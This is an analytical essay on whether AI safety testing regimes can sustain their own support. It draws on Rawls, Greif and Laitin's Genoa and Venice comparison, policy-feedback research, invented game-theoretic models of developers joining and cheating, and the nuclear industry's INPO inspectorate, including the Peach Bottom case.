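# Whether AI safety regimes can sustain their own support through the institutions they create

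## What it means for rules to create their own support

A safety regime is a set of rules and the bodies that write, test and enforce them. Nuclear power and the chemical industry have had such regimes for decades, and companies and governments have recently begun to build them for advanced artificial intelligence. A company that tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities before selling it spends money and loses weeks, and a rival that skips the tests may reach the market first. A regime therefore needs people and organisations who want it to continue. Often their reasons come from outside the regime, such as a bad accident or a government's threat of something harsher. It is harder to say whether a regime can also give its participants reasons to keep it in force that they did not have before it existed.

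Rules create their own support when the way they work gives the people who follow them a reason to continue. Suppose three companies agree, at a time of heavy news coverage, that an outside laboratory will test each new model before release for its ability to help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Two years later the coverage has faded, and the tests still take six weeks. If hospitals and banks have become used to asking for the laboratory's report before they buy, a company that left the scheme would lose those sales, so the scheme itself has given the companies a reason to stay. If nobody outside the three companies has ever read a report, the scheme has created no such reason, even with the same rules and the same early enthusiasm.

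The three companies in the example are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laboratory is an evaluation body, an organisation outside the developer that tests models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Many developers also have a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The hospitals and banks might become a constituency, a group that gains from a regime and is ready to defend it. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that is inside a regime and credibly checked, so the scheme has poor coverage if a fourth company builds equally capable models and never signed.

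### Rawls on stability

Rawls (1999) gave a famous statement of the idea that rules might create their own support. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, he asked which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place in it they would occupy. He let the choosers know the general facts of psychology, partly so that they could ask whether their principles would last. He wrote that a conception of justice "should generate its own support", meaning that when a society's main institutions satisfy the conception's principles, the people living under them should tend to acquire a matching sense of justice and a desire to act on it. A conception that meets this condition is stable. If people would not acquire the desire even under such institutions, that counts against the conception.

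Hédoin (2023), in *In Search of a Stable Consensus*, highlights two conditions that Rawls placed on stability. First, it must be inherent rather than imposed, so that the society generally keeps itself just and can return to a just state after a disturbance. Second, the stable state must be just, since many unjust arrangements are also stable.

Rawls was writing about whole societies and the people who spend their lives in them. A company has no sense of justice as he uses the term, though its engineers and managers may have one, so extending the idea to industrial safety rules is a loose analogy. His account of why well-meaning people may still fail to cooperate applies much more directly.

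Rawls took the distinction between isolation and assurance from the economist Amartya Sen. In an isolation problem, each person does what is rational given what the others do, and everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. If two prisoners both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other does, each prisoner does better by confessing. Free riding on a public good is similar, because a citizen who dodges taxes still gets the army's protection.

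In an assurance problem, people are willing to do their part only if others do theirs. Hédoin illustrates this with a two-person game. If both people act rightly, each gets 3, and if both act wrongly, each gets 1. If only one acts rightly, that person gets 0 and the other gets 2. Acting rightly is therefore better when the other person does the same (3 rather than 2) but worse when the other doesn't (0 rather than 1). With these numbers, it makes sense to act rightly only if one thinks the other person is more likely than not to do so. In a large group, some people will cooperate when they expect only a few others to, while some will cooperate only if they expect nearly everyone to. The group can settle into either of two stable patterns, one with few people complying and one with many.

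Assurance is each participant's grounds for believing that the others are keeping the rules. Rawls thought that even a large society of just people needs a system of penalties to provide it, though the penalties could be mild and might never have to be used. An evaluation body can give AI developers some of this assurance if they can see what it finds about one another.

Assurance is different from a shared stake, a situation in which every participant loses if the rules fail, whoever broke them. If one company's model helps in an attack and the government then halts every company's releases, each developer has a reason to care whether its rivals test properly. But it may have no way of knowing whether they do, and it may be tempted to skimp on its own tests, since doing so adds only a little to the total risk. A shared stake gives developers a reason to want a regime, but someone still has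 to check whether they comply.

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, added a distinction between "stability for the right reasons" and a modus vivendi, which people honour only because the balance of forces makes it prudent. His example of a modus vivendi is religious toleration in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other but either side would have imposed its faith had it gained the upper hand. He conceded that if their numbers stayed roughly equal, such a society might well have a constitution like that of the United States, with full religious liberty. An observer can therefore learn very little about which kind of stability is present from good conduct while the sides are evenly matched, and learns more once one side is strong enough to do without the other's consent. Rawls also described citizens who accept constitutional liberties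 but will resist the law if their own doctrine starts to lose influence. Similarly, an AI developer might support common testing rules while it is level with its rivals and drop them once it is well ahead, or keep them only until it starts losing customers.

The distinction came out of a problem with *A Theory of Justice*. On Hédoin's account, the book's argument needed citizens to share ideals that belong to one particular view of the good life, but free institutions encourage people to disagree about such ideals. The institutions would therefore have eroded the agreement they depended on. Rawls's later solution was political principles that people could endorse from within quite different religions and philosophies, and defend to one another with reasons they all share. Some critics reply that people can publicly state reasons they don't hold, so these statements cannot give anyone assurance.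 A developer's announcement that it takes safety seriously has the same weakness.

Another objection bears more directly on companies and states, which are unlikely to support a safety regime mainly out of moral conviction. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that Rawls underrated self-interest. She draws on formal models of democracies that last because each side finds it worthwhile to maintain them. A party that loses an election may do better by waiting for the next one than by fighting, and if so it will put up with a good deal of inconvenience to keep elections going. On her account, such an agreement can survive large shifts in power. That seems right, so one should not dismiss a regime merely because its members are self-interested. But these models specify conditions under which self-interest is enough, and one would have to check case by case whether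 a particular AI regime meets any such conditions.

### Self-enforcing and self-reinforcing institutions

Basu's models belong to a tradition in game theory that treats rules as self-enforcing when each participant finds it worthwhile to follow them, given that the others do. If nobody has a reason to deviate, it is hard to explain why an institution would change without an outside shock. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) addresses this problem mainly through the concept of a quasi-parameter. This is a feature of the situation, such as the participants' wealth or loyalties, that can be treated as fixed in the short run but that the institution slowly alters by operating.

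Let *E* stand for outside circumstances, *q* for the quasi-parameter, and *S(q)* for the set of circumstances in which everyone still finds it worthwhile to follow the rules. The institution is self-enforcing today if *E* lies inside *S(q)*. It is self-reinforcing if its operation changes *q* in a way that enlarges *S(q)*, and self-undermining if the change shrinks *S(q)*. A safety regime is self-reinforcing if its operation makes participants more willing to keep it, or willing under a wider range of conditions, and self-undermining if its operation does the reverse.

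People can fully obey a self-undermining institution for a long time, because their behaviour changes only when *E* finally falls outside the shrinking set. Greif and Laitin argue that people do not react earlier because they have limited knowledge of the underlying conditions, pay limited attention to them, and have reason to behave as before as long as they expect others to do the same. The eventual change then looks like a sudden crisis, so a decade without visible trouble is rather weak evidence that a regime is not undermining itself.

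Their main example compares two medieval trading cities. Strong clans founded the commune of Genoa around 1096 and shared power through elected consuls. Each of the two main clans expected the other to seize the city if it could, and each held back because the other was armed. From 1154 the Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the threat kept the clans cooperating. They acquired possessions overseas and the city grew rich. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away. The outside threat fell back to its level before 1154, when the clans had been at peace, but control of the city was now worth much more, and they went to war over it. The wealth they had gained by cooperating had narrowed the range of circumstances in which they would cooperate.

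In 1194, after years of especially destructive fighting between clans, the Genoese hired a foreigner, called the podestà, to serve for a year at a time as military leader, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers and collected his high wage only at the end of a successful term. A clan that had seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so his threat to side against any aggressor was credible. This worked for a while, but peace still depended on a balance of arms. The clans went on fortifying their houses, buying followers and teaching their members to avenge insults, until the podestà could no longer restrain them. An evaluation body could plausibly end up in the same position, keeping rivals honest for some years without reducing their rivalry.

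The clans of Venice had also fought for centuries, over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. From 1032 they used councils to limit the Doge's power. They came to choose each Doge through a long sequence of lotteries and delegations, with no more than one member of a family on any committee, and they shared the profits of government among all the important clans, whatever their strength. A clan had little to gain by arming itself, and it expected all the others to unite against it if it tried. The clans gradually became less important, and the arrangement became able to survive in a wider range of circumstances.

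The comparison is limited as evidence about causes. Greif and Laitin think Venice probably started with a less unequal spread of wealth and arms among its clans, and with some able leaders, so part of its success may have been luck. But the two histories do show that institutions can look almost identical and both work at first, even while one is strengthening its own support and the other is weakening it.

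### How policies make friends and enemies

Game theory of this kind explains rather little about who defends a set of rules. Research on policy feedback examines how a policy, once in force, affects who later supports or opposes it and with what resources. Campbell, in *Policy makes Politics*, traces the field to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted the field's findings into two broad kinds. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they also affect how people understand the political world.

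The clearest examples concern organised groups. American veterans of the Civil War organised to demand better pensions only after Congress had begun to make them more generous. Where governments let trade unions run the unemployment funds, workers had a new reason to join a union, and membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level. A policy's design also affected who mobilised. In the 1930s Sweden supported farm prices in a way that suited small farmers and helped ally them with industrial workers. American farm policy in the same years mobilised better-off farmers, whose federation then often worked with conservatives in Congress against urban liberals' measures.

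Policies can create opponents too. In the early 1970s, the United States passed a series of regulatory laws that applied across many industries at once. According to a history that Pierson cites, executives who had identified with a single industry, such as steel or food, discovered that they had common interests and formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable to fight for them. A policy may also destroy a constituency that the government will need later. In a case that Greif and Laitin retell, local business associations in France withered as the state increasingly directed the economy. When the left wanted local partners for its economic programme in the 1980s, it could not find any.

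There are two reasons to be careful with this literature. First, Pierson admitted that the findings were illustrative and that nobody knew how common such effects were. Second, most of the successful cases involve a policy that gives people something, such as a pension or control of a fund. The main benefit of a safety rule is that it prevents accidents, and it is difficult to organise anyone around accidents that did not happen. The rule's most likely defenders are people with a more tangible interest: professional testers, insurers, and perhaps a company that has already paid for compliance and does not want rivals to undercut it.

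Gaining from a policy is also not the same as supporting it. Greif and Laitin make this point in criticizing Pierson's later work, using public pensions as an example. A successful pension scheme lets people live longer and gives them less reason to have children, so over time there are fewer workers to pay for each pensioner and the scheme becomes a worse bargain. But its political support grows because there are more pensioners to vote for it.

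### Two routes to support, and the problem of capture

In these three bodies of theory, an institution can gain support in two ways. It can change what participants gain and lose, as Venice did when it made arming a clan unprofitable. It can also change what participants want and regard as normal. Rawls expected just institutions to do this, and it also happened in Genoa, with worse results, when young people learned to live by their clan's honour. The two changes often happen together. By making clan warfare unprofitable, Venice arguably also helped its people to think of themselves as Venetians.

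Support based on gains is still worth distinguishing from support based on habit or conviction, because the two would probably fail in different ways. Support based on gains is likely to weaken as soon as compliance costs exceed those gains. Support based on habit or conviction may last through a bad year, but it takes longer to grow, outsiders find it hard to distinguish from public relations, and a company may lose it when the staff who hold it leave. An engineer who would be ashamed to release an untested model helps a safety regime, but only as long as managers listen to that engineer.

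Neither route guarantees that the regime does anything useful. A regime is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it exists to restrain. Pierson describes one way this happens, in which the authorities come to depend on information and skilled people that the regulated group controls, and the group uses that dependence to get the policies it wants. AI evaluation looks vulnerable to capture of this kind because testers need access to developers' models and compete with developers for staff.

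A captured regime may be very durable. If the tests are easy to pass, compliance costs the large developers almost nothing, while the certificate reassures the public and the paperwork keeps smaller competitors out. Those developers will defend the regime vigorously, and it may well be self-reinforcing by the definition above. Safety therefore needs a counterpart to the requirement Hédoin finds in Rawls, that only a just stable state is good enough. A safety regime's survival counts in its favour only if the rules still make somebody do something they would otherwise have avoided.

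### Four questions to ask of a regime

1. Who gained a reason to defend the rules? The answer has to name particular groups and say what they would lose if the rules went. Benefits to the public at large do not count for much here unless someone is prepared to act on them.

2. Did that reason come from the institution or from outside it? An accident, a government threat or a change in the public mood can all hold a regime together, much as Barbarossa held Genoa together. If the regime has done nothing in the meantime to build support of its own, it is likely to weaken when the pressure lifts.

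3. Did the support hold when compliance became costly? This is the best available test for telling a modus vivendi from something firmer, and for spotting capture, because a captured regime seldom asks its members for anything expensive. Where no costly moment has yet arrived, the answer is unknown.

4. Who had no stake? Companies or countries outside a regime can undercut it, and people whom it affects but leaves without a voice can turn against it. In Genoa the common people grew richer and better organised under the podestà while the nobles kept them out of government, and they became a faction strong enough to upset the clans' agreements.

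## A worked model of when joining and complying pay

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to join a testing scheme that can impose fines. The developer can stay out, join and follow the rules, or join and secretly break them. Simple algebra shows which features of the scheme would lead the developer to join and comply, and how those features might change as the scheme operates.

### The two conditions

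Let *V* be the value of membership, which depends on coverage, *c*:

*V* = *V0* + *ΔV*·*c*

*V0* is the value of membership with no coverage, and *ΔV* is the value that full coverage would add. Membership plausibly gains value as coverage grows because a hospital has little reason to ask for a laboratory's report when only one small developer can supply it. *V* includes only the benefits that outsiders miss, so it leaves out any general gain in safety, which outsiders get without joining.

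Following the rules costs *C*. A member that secretly breaks them avoids this cost and gains a further *G*, perhaps by releasing a model earlier, but spends *H* on hiding the violation. A sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, costs *F*. It falls on a cheat with probability *p* and, by mistake, on an honest member with probability *q*. (This *q* is unrelated to Greif and Laitin's quasi-parameter.)

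Count staying out as zero. An honest member then expects *V* − *C* − *qF*, and a cheat expects *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*. Honest membership beats staying out if

*V* − *C* − *qF* > 0

and it beats secret cheating if

(*p* − *q*)*F* > *G* + *C* − *H*.

*V* does not appear in the second condition because a cheat enjoys the benefits of membership as much as an honest member does. Making membership more attractive therefore encourages developers to join but does not make them more likely to comply. A larger fine deters cheating but also discourages honest developers from joining if they fear a mistaken sanction. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging honest developers, and fewer mistaken sanctions make both conditions easier to meet.

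The values below are invented, in a common unit such as billions of dollars.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of membership with no coverage | *V0* | 0 |
| Extra value at full coverage | *ΔV* | 0.80 |
| Coverage | *c* | 0.60 |
| Cost of compliance | *C* | 0.20 |
| Extra gain from cheating | *G* | 0.35 |
| Cost of hiding a violation | *H* | 0.10 |
| Loss from a sanction | *F* | 1.46 |
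| Chance of a sanction for a cheat | *p* | 0.50 |
| Chance of a sanction for an honest member | *q* | 0.06 |

Membership is worth 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Mistaken sanctions reduce an honest member's payoff by 0.06 × 1.46 on average, or about 0.09, so joining yields 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.19. For the second condition, the net temptation to cheat is 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.45. A cheat expects to lose 0.44 × 1.46 = 0.64 more in sanctions than an honest member, so complying is better than cheating, also by 0.19. The two margins are equal only because the fine is set at 1.46, and any fine between about 1.02 and 4.67 would satisfy both conditions. With the fine at 1.46, cheating becomes the better choice once *G* exceeds 0.54.

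### How membership tips

Joining is no longer worthwhile when coverage falls below (*C* + *qF* − *V0*)/*ΔV*, which is 0.36 here. At a coverage of 0.30, an honest member is worse off by about 0.05. Some members leave, coverage falls further, and the rest have less reason to stay. Above 0.36, each developer that joins makes joining more attractive to the next. Two schemes with identical rules could therefore end up with nearly all developers or almost none, depending on their initial coverage. A government could subsidize membership until coverage passed 0.36 and then withdraw the subsidy, and the scheme's own benefits would keep its members in.

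Joining such a scheme is self-reinforcing. At a coverage of 0.60, compliance costs could nearly double, from 0.20 to 0.39, before honest members wanted to leave. At 0.90, they could rise to 0.63. But cheating would become worthwhile at 0.39 in both cases, because the second condition does not depend on coverage. A scheme could attract almost every developer while most of them secretly ignored its rules. Expelling cheats would help, because the loss from a sanction would then include *V* and grow with coverage.

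The tipping result also assumes that staying out is always worth zero. In practice, an outsider may do better as coverage grows, because it can release untested models while more of its rivals wait for test results. If staying out were worth 0.40 at full coverage, and proportionally less below it, the threshold would double to 0.72 and the scheme at 0.60 coverage would unravel. Penalties for outsiders, such as the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, have the opposite effect.

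### Adding time

The following illustration uses rates of change invented for this report. Suppose the testers learn from experience, so that *p* rises by 0.05 a year, and that *G* grows as AI models become more valuable. Everything else stays the same. The table gives the compliance margin, which is the payoff from honesty minus the payoff from cheating.

| Year | Detection, *p* | Margin if *G* grows 10% a year | Margin if *G* grows 30% a year |
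|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

With 30% growth, cheating becomes slightly better for developers than complying by year three, even though the testers have improved exactly as much as in the other case. A regime can therefore improve and still fail to deter cheating if the temptation to cheat grows faster. The joining margin stays at 0.19 throughout, so the developers would have no reason to resign and would probably stay and cheat. Their conduct would give no warning in the first two years, because they would all still be complying. Greif and Laitin describe the same delay in self-undermining institutions.

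Slower growth only postpones the problem. The chance of detection can't rise above 100%, which it would reach in year ten, but *G* has no obvious limit. At 10% growth, cheating would pay from year 14 even if the testers caught every cheat, unless the fine rose too.

### Trust and shared danger

In the worked model, other developers matter only through coverage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) focuses on what developers expect of one another, using two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners. It identifies five factors that favour cooperation: trust that the other will cooperate, large gains if both do, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that defects alone, and large losses if both defect.

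These factors can partly substitute for one another. In Hédoin's two-person game, raising the payoff for acting rightly together from 3 to 5 would lower the confidence each player needs in the other from 50% to 25%. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, so some payoff has to change first. Askell and colleagues add that trust can keep rising or falling as each company responds to the trust the other shows. They acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may defect without meaning to, and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement. Vague rules would make compliance unclear in a testing scheme, letting cheats escape and exposing honest members to mistaken sanctions.

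Shared danger can produce restraint without any regime. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they cannot sustain restraint. If it is high, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

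Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's progress only when a model is deployed. In part of the middle range, firms hold back only if this delay in seeing progress is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build up a lead before its rival can respond. An evaluation body that reported on unreleased models could shorten the delay and so support restraint where the danger alone would not be enough.

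Such reports could backfire late in a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that learns its rival is close to artificial general intelligence may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper recommends combining verification with some sharing of the prize, which resembles how Venice divided the profits of government among its clans. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. The temptation *G* is therefore probably larger for a company that is losing, and an industry average could hide the member most likely to cheat.

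### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

In evolutionary models, companies tend to copy strategies that have earned others more, rather than calculate which is best. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in an accident. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the paper's formulas give three ranges of accident risk. Below about 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Above about 78%, most developers come to work safely without any intervention. In between, safety is better for the group, but most developers come to neglect it.

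Punishing all unsafe work could suppress worthwhile risk-taking in the lowest range, so Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to pledge to work safely, and sanctioned only those that broke the pledge. Developers willing to pledge worked unsafely when a partner refused, so refusing gave no advantage over them. This option reduced unsafe work in much of the middle range and let risk-taking continue in the lowest. Where punishment was inefficient, however, some developers pledged and then cheated.

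The case against over-regulation in this model assumes that an accident harms only the developer that took the risk. If an AI system helped somebody make a virus, the public would bear most of the loss, and the developer's honesty in refusing to pledge would hardly matter.

Han's *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) separates joining from complying in a more general model that is not about AI. An institution has a fixed budget per player for rewarding members who keep their commitment or punishing those who break it. With a budget of 2, in units where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, rewards can sustain compliance when a pair's joint cost of joining is as high as 6, but punishment can do so only up to 2. Rewards make honest members better off than outsiders, whereas punishment affects only members who cheat. Rewarding players merely for joining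 also helps, but if too much of the budget goes on this, players who join and then cheat take over. Han assumes that rewards and punishments are equally cost-effective, and notes that rewards may become expensive when most players comply.

Somebody also has to do the checking. In the worked example, cheating becomes worthwhile if detection slips only from 0.50 to below 0.37. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators who can save money by not enforcing the rules. In its basic version, enforcement never pays the regulator, however severe the punishment for developers. A reward for catching violators can help, but in the model's equations it vanishes when every developer complies, so a regulator that succeeds completely loses its reason to keep checking. Users can also trust AI only when the regulator has a good record. A lax regulator then loses the funding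 that comes with AI adoption, even if all the developers are behaving well. This works if enforcement is not too expensive.

### Races against time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the closest published counterpart to the three-year example. It models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. Each pays for monitoring, which must be intense enough to deter a secret advance but cheap enough that both still prefer the agreement to a race. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. As it falls, deterrence requires more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the countries would no longer find the required amount worth paying for.

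Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If both countries did matching, verified safety research, the agreement would extend to month 25.5, because cooperation would be worth more. Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them, so the dates are weak evidence. But the mechanism is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the three-year example, which assumes that better detection costs the members nothing.

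A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three competing developers. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule binding all three. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and in the model it does not slow the race. In the notation above, its *F* is close to zero unless an audit can damage a company's reputation or sales. Without such a loss, members comply only if hiding a violation costs more than they gain from the violation.

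### What the models leave out

All these models hold fixed what the participants want, even the evolutionary models, in which players may switch strategies. They therefore cover support based on gains but not support based on habit or conviction. Suppose that after three years of testing, engineers regard an untested release as shameful, and managers know that somebody would report one. Hiding a violation would become harder. If *H* rose from 0.10 to 0.25, the compliance margin in the 30% case would be 0.14 in year three instead of slightly negative. Experience could also work against the scheme if managers came to see the fine as a price for skipping tests. The algebra can include either change once someone supplies a number, but it doesn't help predict which will happen.

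The model also treats the rules as fixed, though members would certainly lobby over them. Regulatory capture would look like an improvement in it. If large developers won easier tests and *C* fell from 0.20 to 0.02, both margins would rise from 0.19 to 0.37.

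## The nuclear power industry's own safety inspectorate

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the owners of America's reactors to set and police their own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. In December the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its members' plants. By the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

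INPO has since become a favourite example of industry self-regulation. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for oil companies, and the commission's 2011 report describes in detail how INPO worked.

### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, draws on well over a hundred interviews. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". Afterwards, the owners realised that another utility's mistake could close their own plants. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

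*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains why an accident at one nuclear plant threatened the whole industry. Countries can make electricity in other ways, so they can give up all their reactors after one bad accident, as several European countries decided to do after the Fukushima accident of 2011. By contrast, governments regard banking as essential, so a reckless bank does not threaten the existence of other banks in the same way.

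Operators had an earlier shared stake in one another's safety, but it had not been enough to make them police one another. In 1975 Congress made every reactor operator liable for part of the cost of a major accident at any American plant. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the operators still created no effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. They would have to pay only after a disaster, which presumably none of them expected.

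A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that the other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, which they abruptly did.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

An INPO inspection team usually has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. At the time of the oil spill commission's report, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and then a week or two writing its report. The borrowed engineers took what they had learned back to their own plants.

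The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At dinner INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which one former utility executive compared to winning an Academy Award. The meeting gives the owners assurance about one another, but the public does not see the grades.

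The grades also affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, pays for damage and lost output at their plants and charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending its cover. No utility had tried this by 2011. In the worked model, the threat to withdraw cover raises *V* and so encourages owners to join. The link between grades and premiums also encourages them to comply, since a badly run plant costs more to insure even if its owner stays in INPO.

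INPO has the backing of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO keeps its assessments confidential but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. Gunningham and Rees, whose work Trout cites, argue that a constant threat of further regulation is crucial to sustaining the industry's self-regulation.

INPO's structure makes it look very easy to capture. The utilities pay for it, their executives sit on its board, and they employ many of its inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether a body with this funding can be impartial. The best reply is that each utility wants INPO to be strict with the other 25. But this doesn't prevent capture if they would all prefer an easier standard, which is one reason the regulator matters.

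### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a long letter about the plant. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). According to the letter, INPO found clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. It returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and went to see him. In October 1986 the grade improved slightly, to 4.

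The plant ran for fifteen months after getting its rating of 5, until the NRC shut it down on 31 March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. The company's own investigation heard claims that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point, and that some had played video games or had rubber band fights.

The oil spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. Pate's letter gives a different account and is probably the better source, since INPO had no obvious reason to play down its own role. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the control room more professional. They complained to management without success, then reported the operators to the NRC. The letter's chronology first mentions sleeping operators at the shutdown, so INPO's inspectors may well have missed them.

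INPO's influence grew once the reactors were idle. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would probably not last because corporate management had not changed. In September INPO again rated the plant 5. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

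Pate's letter called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show the letter to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners. INPO also asked for it to be published, according to a commissioner at the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988). Austin resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, follows Rees in crediting INPO with removing both the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

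Peach Bottom seems to be better evidence that INPO needed the regulator than that INPO was powerful, though it became a symbol of INPO's power within the industry. INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run but could not get the managers to change. The insurer, NEIL, presumably knew too, because it had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluation reports. NRC records show a $200,000 penalty in June 1986, which did not fix the problem either. The shutdown reportedly cost the company $58 million by January 1988, 290 times as much as the penalty. Later in 1988 the NRC (1988) imposed its largest fine on a utility up to then. In the model's terms, INPO provided much of the detection, *p*, but the NRC provided most of the sanction, *F*. INPO contributed to the sanction by going over the executives' heads to the board, which could replace them.

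### Did safety improve, and why?

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. These figures come from an interested party, and output mainly measures productivity.

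*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) is a more careful study. It examines unplanned outages at 47 plants that were running before the accident. Most of these outages begin with a scram, an emergency halt to the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and can turn one fault into several. After adjusting for how recently each plant had refuelled and how long its last outage was, the study found that the average risk of an unplanned outage was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower by 1986–91.

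Most of the improvement was at plants that had been among the worst. Pressure on poor performers could explain this, but so could luck, since plants that have had an unusually bad few years tend to do better afterwards. Luck can't easily explain why the average fell by half, though. Peach Bottom's two reactors hardly shared in the improvement. In 1986–91 their estimated risk was still about 95% of the average before the accident, despite INPO's warnings.

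It is much harder to say who deserves the credit. INPO and a tougher NRC arrived at almost the same time and covered every plant, so there is no comparison group. Both pressed for better training, and the number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. David and colleagues refer in their abstract to "NRC-led efforts". *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in federal safety regulation, and of a shift by state commissions towards disallowing more of the utilities' operating costs. INPO probably helped, mainly by spreading good practice between plants, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

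Financial incentives may also have improved safety. From about 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold roughly half of America's reactors to independent companies that sold power on competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO, NEIL and the NRC oversaw both groups, so their presence cannot explain the difference. In an article for LSE (2014), Hausman suggested that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better, and that the old owners had weaker incentives to do so because regulated prices covered their costs. She also warned that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that plants still need strict regulation. A replication study later raised several issues with her result, and she replied in *Comment* (Hausman, 2019).

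### Do AI developers share a reputation?

Trout argues in his 2025 article that frontier developers are in much the same position as reactor owners, because they share a stake in their industry's reputation but each is tempted to leave precautions to the others. Good intentions would not solve the problem, since the developer that most underestimates a danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might be the start of something like INPO but has "a very long way to go".

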